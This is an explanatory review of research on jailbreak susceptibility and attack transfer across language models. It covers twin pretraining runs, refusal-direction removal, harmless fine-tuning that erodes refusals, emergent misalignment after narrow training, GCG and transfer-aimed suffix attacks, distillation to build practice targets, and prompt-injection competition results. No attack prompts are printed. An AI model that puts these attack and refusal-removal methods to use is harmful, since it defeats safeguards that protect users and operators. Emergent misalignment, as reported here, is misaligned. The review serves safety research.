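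Few prompts work reliably on every model. The share that worked reliably was 16.2% for both twins of a pair, 6.8% for all six models of a recipe, and 0.5%, or about 16 prompts, for all 75 models with the first post-training seed. Part of this decline occurs because a prompt must work on more models to count.

Rankings of attacks carried over less well than single prompts. The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs (95% interval 55% to 79%), but on another run with the same data in only 27% (19% to 35%). A change at the top can be trivial if several templates are nearly tied, so the size of the lead matters:

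| Lead of one template over another on the first model | Reversed on the twin | Reversed on another run with the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percentage points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 percentage points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

Each template's success rate is based on only 5 to 24 prompts, but the same was true for twins, and the templates' order mostly stayed the same between them. If one attack does 15 points better than another on a single model, that is little evidence of which would do better on a retrained version.

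A model's pattern of weaknesses can identify the pretraining run it came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched the other 75 models to the references by how closely their weaknesses correlated. With all the prompts, every model matched the reference from its own run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% of matches were correct on average, compared with 1 in 75 by chance. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder. With all the prompts, the method got 24 of 50 right, compared with about two by chance.

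### Is 0.811 high or low?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two profiles have in common. For 0.811 that is about 66%, and for the twins' 0.984 about 97%. The size of the disagreement on a typical prompt may be easier to picture. If two models have the same average rate, the same variance *v* across prompts and a correlation of *r*, the root-mean-square difference between their rates on a prompt is

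√(2*v*(1 − *r*)).

For the recipe with the reruns, *v* is about 0.115 after removing sampling noise. The formula then gives a difference of about 21 percentage points between separate runs and about 6 between twins. A prompt that succeeds half the time on one model might easily succeed 30% or 70% of the time on a model from another run.

This agreement is high enough that an attacker could collect the best prompts from one run and use them effectively on another with the same data. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. They used separate answers to choose the prompts and to score them, so that lucky draws would not count. On a different run with the same data, the prompts succeeded only about 7% less often than on the first model.

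Much of the agreement, however, has little to do with shared training data. Some templates work well against nearly every model, and some requests are easy for nearly every model to refuse. Because the HarmBench prompts combine templates with requests, the researchers could estimate both effects for each model and subtract them. The remainder is how much better or worse each combination worked than its template and request would predict. The correlation between remainders was still 0.946 for twins, but it fell to 0.421 for runs on the same data and 0.365 for runs on different data.

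For a tester who needs the exact list of prompts that break a model, 0.811 is therefore low. Knowledge of which templates are strong and which requests are easily refused transfers fairly well between runs, but the exceptions mostly do not, and a developer would need to know those to fix particular failures.

### Refusal inside separate runs

Models from separate runs could differ because they refuse by different mechanisms, or because they share a mechanism that sorts prompts differently in each. To find out which, Chang and colleagues examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a prompt. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. A model is more likely to refuse a prompt whose activation lies further along this direction.

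The researchers examined twelve models from three runs on one data recipe, and all twelve depended on such a direction. Removing it raised their compliance with plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. The directions of twins were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.947, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The average cosine between directions from different runs was −0.021, and removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect.

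Two runs can represent the same property in different coordinates, so directions at right angles may still reflect the same mechanism. When the researchers rotated one model's activations to line up with another's, a direction transferred between the models produced, on average, 90% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. It met their criterion for success in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it, because for one of the base models the alignment seemed to rely on chat template text that is the same in every prompt.

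In a second experiment, the researchers tested how the mechanism treats individual prompts. Late in the network, they changed each prompt's position along one model's refusal direction to match its standardised position in a model from another run. In the first three pairs, the correlation between the two models' profiles rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, compared with 0.98 for twins. Across twelve pairings, the change closed 49% of the gap to the twins' level (95% interval 47% to 52%). Giving the same values to the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar.

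A single number per prompt can therefore account for about half of the difference between runs. Separate runs seem to learn a similar way of refusing but assign some prompts different values on the scale. The experiment covered one data recipe and one model size, and it leaves the other half of the difference unexplained.

### Small models, an imperfect judge and one kind of safety training

The models in the study are far smaller than commercial ones. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, rather than declining steadily as the researchers had predicted. When they counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. Most jailbreaks also worked on the smallest models, which left less variation to compare. These figures are not a sound basis for estimating the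 gap in a model a hundred times larger. Testing even a moderately larger model takes a lot of compute. When another group pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models, each run took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

The choice of judge matters less for the correlations than for the rates. WildGuard counted many refusals as compliance, which nearly doubled the average rate. With Qwen3Guard, the correlations for the three kinds of pair were 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815, so their order stayed the same, but the gap between the first two shrank to 0.145.

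In the human labels on four models, twins also had a higher average correlation than separate runs (0.635 against 0.479). Both figures are uncorrected, and they are low because each model had only three answers per prompt. The interval around the difference is wide, so the labels are much better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. On the WildJailbreak prompts alone, the interval included zero.

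The labelling also had a weakness. The two authors who did it settled their disagreements by discussion, and 214 of the 332 disputed labels ended up matching the choice of the author who had registered the prediction. But neither author knew which model had produced an answer, and the difference was also positive with each author's original labels (0.144 and 0.124).

The most important limit is that every model in the main comparison had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also replaced the 110,800 safety examples with an equal number from other public datasets. Among models trained on the new examples, the correlation was 0.966 for twins and 0.788 for separate runs, much the same gap as before. But between models from the same pretraining run that were trained on different sets of safety examples, the correlation was only 0.558. They had predicted that it would stay above 0.811.

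Most of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts. Across the two safety sets, models from the same run had a correlation of 0.390 on those prompts, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench jailbreaks. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, which probably explains much of the difference. The fingerprint also weakened. With all the prompts, it still matched all twelve retrained models to their own pretraining runs, though by thin margins. With 50 prompts, its success rate fell from 98% to 14%.

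In this experiment, new safety examples had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than a new pretraining run did. The pretraining run therefore matters more than the pretraining data only while post-training stays fixed.

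## How much does further training change what a model falls for?

Models in everyday use differ far more in their later training than those in the twin study did, because companies and individuals fine-tune released models to answer customers, write code or do other jobs. Few intend to change how a model handles harmful requests, but the training often changes it anyway.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues provided the early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024; preprint 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, though their safety declined less than after training on harmful examples.

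### One recipe, several seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how repeatable this loss is. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each dataset, none of them safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds for five epochs (full passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, for a total of 100. A control experiment added 50 more.

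The checkpoints answered 440 plainly worded unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that an automatic judge counted as fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in all four combinations, and later epochs either raised it further or left it level.

The size of the rise varied between training seeds. The widest gap was for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, at temperature 0.7, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of that gap is sampling noise. The noise in one score has a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points, so the highest and lowest of five scores from one unchanged model could easily differ by 4 or 5 points. The gap is also the largest of many that the study measured. The training seed probably did affect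 the score here, but by less than nine points.

The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise came from the models learning to follow instructions, not from losing refusals they had already learned. The comparison between seeds would still be valid.

Fraser and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the damage comes from new content or from fine-tuning itself. They had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers with the same procedure. Harmfulness ended up only slightly above the starting level, far below the scores after training on the original answers. On the Dolly questions, it fell after the first epoch. Most of the damage therefore comes from new content or formatting in the original answers.

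Fine-tuning through a company's own service can have a different effect. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's interface, it scored lower for harmfulness than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training, whose effect an outsider cannot separate from that of the data.

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how much the seed matters. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, made with five harmless datasets and three seeds. Each fine-tune was given 288 plain harmful requests under greedy decoding, which removes most of the sampling noise. The compliance rates of fine-tunes that differed only in their seed were typically 5 percentage points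 apart, and at most 26. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning and with 59.0%, 34.4% or 47.2% after training on Alpaca, depending on the seed.

Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds met that threshold and others didn't, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reached either conclusion.

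In the twin study, by contrast, a new post-training seed had little effect on which jailbreaks worked. Its post-training used more than a million examples, many of them about safety, while most of Cao and colleagues' runs used 1,600 examples, none of them about safety. Chance probably affects the result of a short run more, and harmless data doesn't restore refusals that the training happens to weaken.

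### Which data and which requests

The type of data mattered more than the seed. Most of the fine-tunes used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Among the LoRA fine-tunes of the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 cases, on Dolly in 18 and on a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

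The training method and the starting model mattered too. Updating all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction datasets raised its compliance to between 54% and 84%, compared with 34% to 59% for LoRA. Qwen3 32B's compliance never exceeded 22% after training on the same three datasets.

A change of style may be enough to change a model's susceptibility. Markovic (2026), in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that researchers at UNSW Sydney fine-tuned older models on more than 57,000 messages written by drunk people. The original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal a confided secret in 6% of test stories. Fine-tuning raised the figure to 75%, but prompting the original model to answer like a drunk person raised it to 54%. Much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning can therefore come from a role that a prompt could also set.

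Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tunes. It worked as well on every fine-tune as on the original when applied to activations at the last word of the request. But at the last piece of the chat template, just before the answer begins, activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side in the fine-tunes with weakened refusal. The shift was largest for the requests that a fine-tune complied with.

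The original model's scores at that position were poor predictors of which requests the fine-tuned models would comply with. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.45 to 0.68 at separating later compliance from later refusal. The same classifier applied to the fine-tuned models scored 0.70 to 0.96. Fine-tuning therefore did more than make the model accept requests it had nearly accepted before, and a list of the original model's borderline cases would poorly predict what a fine-tuned version accepts.

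### When the measurement changes the answer

Some of the reported damage may be an artefact of testing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian group behind the five-seed experiment fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five datasets under four LoRA settings. After each of five epochs, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. They also measured how well the models had learned the intended task and how coherent their answers were.

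Two of the datasets taught the models to reply with a single letter or a yes-or-no answer, and some of the models then answered unsafe questions the same way. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter is no use to an attacker. The measured harmfulness of Qwen3 8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers attribute such increases largely to models that had lost the ability to write a normal answer.

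Even when the answers were coherent, the measured effect of further training could depend on the questions. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics problems, its harmfulness was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on another collection of questions. The direction of change could also depend on the judge. Between the first and fifth epochs of training Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, Llama Guard classified fewer answers as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge classified more as compliant. The two judges were measuring different things, since an answer can comply with a request and still be harmless.

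In the follow-up, safety usually fell in the first two epochs and then recovered, whereas the earlier finding was that harmfulness rises or stays level with more training. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as when they started, and Qwen3 4B, which started with a harmfulness rate of 27%, had become safer. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. Because users tend to pick the final, most accurate checkpoint, tests of early checkpoints may overstate the loss of safety in the models that people deploy.

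### Fine-tunes that people publish

Fine-tunes on public sites are trained in less uniform ways than those made in laboratories. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited some public fine-tunes before testing a method for repairing them. They began with about 2,700 models on the Hugging Face site that derive from four small base models. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300, and a language model then scored how well each model's page documented its task, method, data and safety. They read the best-documented pages and chose a varied set by hand, including some deliberately unsafe models. Their sample is therefore not representative of what people download.

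The main audit covered derivatives of two models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B. It used 15 public tests, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table shows how many points each fine-tune lost compared with its instruction-tuned original, so a negative number means it improved. The safety score averages five tests, including one of jailbreaks and one of prompt injections. The last column measures refusal of harmless requests.

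| Fine-tune | Family | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 |
| Abliterated | Llama | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 |
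| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 |

The safety scores of the seven Llama fine-tunes span about 20 points, and those of the four Qwen fine-tunes about 32. The Llama fine-tunes lost an average of 3.1 points of safety. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points because they count the plain pretrained model, which lost 17.5 points, as one of the fine-tunes. The Qwen fine-tunes were, on average, slightly safer than the original model.

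A model's stated purpose predicted its safety poorly. One coding model lost 13.5 points and another lost 3.1, while the three models trained to call software functions ranged from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 18.5. The model that gained 18.5 points also refused far more harmless requests, which makes its gain less impressive. Abliterated, named after a technique for removing refusals, surprisingly lost only 1.9 points. Either the edit did little or the combined score is not very sensitive to refusal.

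The audit cannot show how much of the spread is due to chance, because each public model comes from a single training run with its own data and method. It suggests that the original model's safety score predicts the score of any particular derivative only to within perhaps 10 or 20 points.

### Equal scores before, unequal losses after

Testing a model just before a round of training may not reveal how much safety that round will remove. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) made six branches from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft answers with critiques. All branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers and here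 taught them to refuse.

After this stage, the web branch and the safety branch were within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety branch was ahead on none of them. Both then trained on the same 60,000 pairs of answers, learning to favour the one that people or models had preferred for its helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured the effect as refusal erosion:

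refusal erosion = refusal rate before the further training − refusal rate after it.

A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests before and 50% after has lost 30 points. The web branch lost an average of 32.2 points and the safety branch 24.0, across three sets of harmful requests and three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.8 points for the web branch and 0.1 for the safety branch, so the difference between the branches is unlikely to be due to chance.

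The matched scores did not reveal this difference because a refusal rate only measures how a model behaves with its present weights, while erosion also depends on how those weights respond to new training. For example, one model might refuse a request with a probability of 99% and another with 60%. Both would usually count as refusing, but a small update could make only the second comply. Lu and colleagues' result does not depend on this explanation, and a finer measure of refusal might have revealed some of the difference in advance.

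Further tests support the result. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. The order of the earlier training also mattered. With the same safety and web text, average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

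The effect is smaller in models that have had more pretraining. The 500 million tokens of safety text made up about 1% of the early checkpoint's training. When added after 504 billion tokens, they reduced erosion by only 3.0 points, with wide variation between seeds. When added after 4 trillion tokens, they reduced it by about 0.5 points. A commercial developer would need a much larger final batch of safety text to get the same protection, if the method works at that scale at all. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. Even so, the result means that two models with equal test scores today can score quite differently after the same update.

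### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people when asked ordinary questions.

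In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

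| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect was significant with both seeds in only the first two models. It was significant with one seed in three more, and with neither in the other seven. Counting significant results makes the effect look more erratic than the gaps do. The five models with at least one significant result all had positive gaps with both seeds, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's gap of 1.34 was not significant although it was larger than either of Qwen3-235B's. The size of the effect clearly varies with the seed, but a non-significant result with one seed does not mean that the effect was absent.

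Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is and what controls it. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it mostly to training for too long. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment. But the safe stopping point depended on the seed. Qwen3-235B could train for 24 of 40 steps without becoming misaligned with one seed, but only 12 with the other, when it had learned just 75% of the task. When the researchers replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could no longer prevent this without leaving much of the task unlearned.

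Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a closer link between learning and misalignment. In most of their experiments, broad behaviour got worse as the model fitted the narrow data better. When they trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, no run learned the advice equally well with meaningfully less misalignment. This agrees better with the medical result than with the one for code. Perhaps bad advice to people is closer to general harmfulness than insecure code is, so a model cannot learn to give it without also learning much of that harmfulness.

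Zhang and colleagues also found that the misalignment varied across questions. A model's activations before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. The starting model therefore partly determines which questions bring out the bad behaviour, and the new data helps determine how much of it there is.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. The researchers reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, again with risky financial advice, and then trained the model on safe advice. As few as 40 examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Their evidence is stronger against the quick cure than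 against the original misalignment, which they did observe, and it comes mainly from a single model.

These results don't show that misaligned models are easier to manipulate. Rao and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they saw no strong change in how it responded to a standard set of harmful requests. A fine-tuned model can therefore fail one kind of safety test and look normal on the other.

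### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and refusal comes from plain harmful requests. For example, SORRY-Bench also includes requests reworded with persuasion techniques, but Fraser and colleagues used only the plain ones. Such tests show whether a model still refuses direct requests, but they show much less about jailbreaks, which work on models that do refuse them. An attacker hardly needs a jailbreak if a fine-tune already complies with half of all plain requests, but a fine-tune that still refuses them may have become more vulnerable to jailbreaks, less vulnerable, or vulnerable to different ones.

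In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and ran three automated attacks that search for text that will jailbreak a model. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model, 20.4% after training on Alpaca, and 20.0% to 21.7% after training on engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. Training on either of two sets of harmful examples raised the rate much more, to 42.5% for one and 61.7% for the other.

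The increases after harmless training are too small to be convincing. The study reports one fine-tune per dataset, and its published success rates for each attack are all consistent with a test of 80 prompts. If so, the largest increase from ordinary domain data, 5 percentage points on one attack, would be just four more successful prompts.

These results look mild next to Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the same model's compliance with plain requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Pandey and colleagues also trained differently, using a lower learning rate and stopping each run at a fixed level of training error. The contrast therefore shows that a change in either jailbreak resistance or plain refusal is an unreliable estimate of a change in the other, but not that jailbreak resistance survives fine-tuning better.

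Attacks that search for new text measure how easily an attacker can find something that works, not whether an old prompt still works. The twin study's replacement of safety data is more direct evidence of whether old prompts still work.

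## When does an attack found on one model work on another?

An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker built it on. For example, an online shop's assistant may be a private fine-tune of a public model. The shop might block someone who sends its assistant thousands of odd messages, but anyone can download the public model, attack it for weeks and then try the most successful attacks on the assistant. Whether an attack transfers depends partly on how closely the two models are related. It also depends on how strong the attack is and how well the second model resists attacks in general, so an attack can fail on a closely related model and still work on a rival company's model.

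### What a transfer rate counts

An attacker builds an attack on one model, the source, and then tries it on another, the target. The transfer success rate is the share of these attacks that work on the target, but published figures differ in which attacks they count. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, divides the successes on the target by all the prompts built on the source, including those that failed on the source. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also divides by all the prompts, but counts a success only if the prompt worked on both models. Other studies include only attacks that had already worked on the source.

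Suppose an attacker builds 100 prompts on model A, and 50 of them work there. Of those 50, 20 also work on model B, and so do 5 of the 50 that failed on A. The transfer success rate is 25% if it means the share of all 100 prompts that work on B, and 20% if it means the share that work on both models. If only the prompts that worked on A count, it is 40%.

A low success rate on the target can also mean the attack was weak to begin with. Xu and colleagues therefore define a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. In the example it is 25 / 50, or 0.5.

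### From a released model to its fine-tunes

Tan and colleagues studied the online shop's situation. They fine-tuned eight open chat models, seven with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, each on five harmless datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They call the eight released models "pretrained", but all of them had already been through safety post-training. The results are therefore evidence about fine-tunes of a finished assistant, and weaker evidence about assistants that different companies build from the same base model.

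The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so lost refusals alone do not explain why an attack worked on them.

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers ran GCG, a standard automated method, on the released model to find a suffix, which is text added after the request that makes the model comply. They then tried each suffix on the fine-tunes. For comparison, they also ran GCG directly on each fine-tune, which an attacker could do only with that fine-tune's weights. Their own method looks for prompts that will transfer by favouring those whose internal representations in the released model resemble those of prompts that had transferred to other fine-tunes. The table shows average success rates over the five fine-tunes of each model.

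| Released model | GCG, built on the released model | GCG, built on the fine-tune itself | Transfer-aimed method, built on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
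| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

Despite the low rates in the first column, the fine-tunes had evidently kept many of the released model's weaknesses. The transfer-aimed method built its prompts without using the fine-tune, yet in every row it succeeded more often than GCG run directly on the fine-tune. GCG was evidently poor at finding the remaining weaknesses. It worked only 30% to 70% of the time when the researchers ran it on the fine-tune itself, and GCG prompts built on the released model worked between a third and just over half as often.

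To get these high rates, an attacker needs to make several fine-tunes of the released model and learn from them which prompts carry over. In each test, the method learned from the other four fine-tunes, which were trained on different data from the target but with the same settings. But a company that trains for longer, or adds safety examples, may end up with a model further from the original.

Tan and colleagues also tested some heavier changes on the models fine-tuned on Alpaca. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the transfer rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits changed the rate by at most 6 points in either direction. On two models with 70 billion parameters, the rate was 52% to 64%, but the researchers fine-tuned these using only LoRA, not full fine-tuning.

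A shared origin helped attacks transfer but wasn't essential. Prompts built on one model with the transfer-aimed method often succeeded more than 60% of the time on fine-tunes of another, though those built on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37%. Prompts built on a fine-tune's own base model usually worked best, but those built on Qwen 7B worked better on a fine-tune of DeepSeek than on a fine-tune of Qwen.

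In one of the paper's defence experiments, the researchers used a secret key to reorder and rescale the released model's weights in a way designed to leave all its answers unchanged, then fine-tuned it as before. Across four models, the transfer-aimed method's success rate fell from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of ordinary performance. The rescaling is the likelier cause, because it changes how far each training step moves the model, while reordering units should make no difference to training. If the result holds up, two fine-tunes can start from models that give identical answers, train on the same data and still end up with different weaknesses.

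Attacks can transfer less well between models that share only a base model than between a released model and its fine-tune. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports that suffixes built on Vicuna 7B transferred poorly to Llama 2 7B Chat, even though both come from the same foundation model. Their developers had trained them very differently, and Llama 2 Chat had much more safety training. Similarly, new safety examples in the twin study changed which jailbreaks worked even when the pretraining run stayed the same.

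### Similar representations

Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a jailbreak prompt that worked on the released Llama 2 7B would also work on a fine-tune of it. The classifier used the activations that the prompt produced in the released model, and it was about 75% accurate on a fine-tune left out of its training data. Layers in the second half of the network gave the best predictions.

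Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose a more general explanation. If two models represent ordinary text in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations should exploit much the same flaw in the other. They tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gave 380 source-target pairs. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, and each model answered each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times.

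To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations about four fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the most similar activations in that model. The similarity of two models is the number of instruction-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their two lists for each instruction would contain 140 different neighbours, and the similarity would be 60 / 140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare.

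The measure depends only on which instructions lie near each other, so rotating one model's activations would not change it. This fits the twin study's finding that refusal directions carried over between separate pretraining runs only after such a rotation.

Angell and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 1 for being both harmful and useful. They defined a prompt's strength as its average score over ten answers from the source model, and counted the prompt as breaking the target model if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5. They then measured how well strength on the source separated the prompts that broke the target from those that did not. Their statistic is the chance that a random prompt from the first group was stronger on the source than a random prompt from the second.

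No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The statistic compares which prompts work on each model, not how often they work. A robust model and a weak one could score well if the few prompts that broke the robust model were also the most effective on the weak one. Some of the agreement must come from techniques that work well, or fail, on nearly every model, as it did in the twin study.

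Models with similar representations tend to share other things too, such as training text, methods and safety examples, any of which could cause transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the target. They did this for three pairs from different families. They trained the student to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing. The training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

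Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. The largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. After training, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the target in all three pairs, as did new suffixes found by automated search on the student.

This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of existing models, because the researchers chose what to change. But it does not separate the effect of representations from other effects of training. Imitation also changes a student's style of answering, and any further training can change which prompts work best on it. Researchers could check this by training the same student on answers from an unrelated third model and seeing whether transfer to the original target improves just as much. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who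 may be able to build a better practice target from a commercial model's answers to harmless questions.

### Attacks on robust models travel further

Outsiders cannot inspect the representations of most commercial models, but they can run the same attacks on all of them. After the prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models in the competition, including the one it had originally broken, and on two further models. Models that could not process images received 2,449 of the attacks. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

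| Model that the attacks had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

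Over the whole set of attacks, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 2.5% overstates how well attacks transfer to Opus, because it includes attacks that people had built on Opus itself. Those account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes, so attacks built on other models worked on Opus less than 2% of the time.

Some asymmetry is inevitable when one model is easier to break than another. Take a pool of 1,000 attacks, of which 10 work on a robust model, 100 work on a weak one and 8 work on both. Of the attacks that work on the robust model, 80% transfer to the weak one. In the other direction only 8% do, although the same eight attacks produce both figures. For any common pool of attacks,

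(transfer from A to B) / (transfer from B to A) = (attacks that work on B) / (attacks that work on A).

The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence that robust and weak models have different kinds of weakness. The size of the overlap is more informative. In the example, eight of the robust model's ten attacks worked on the weak model, compared with the one expected by chance.

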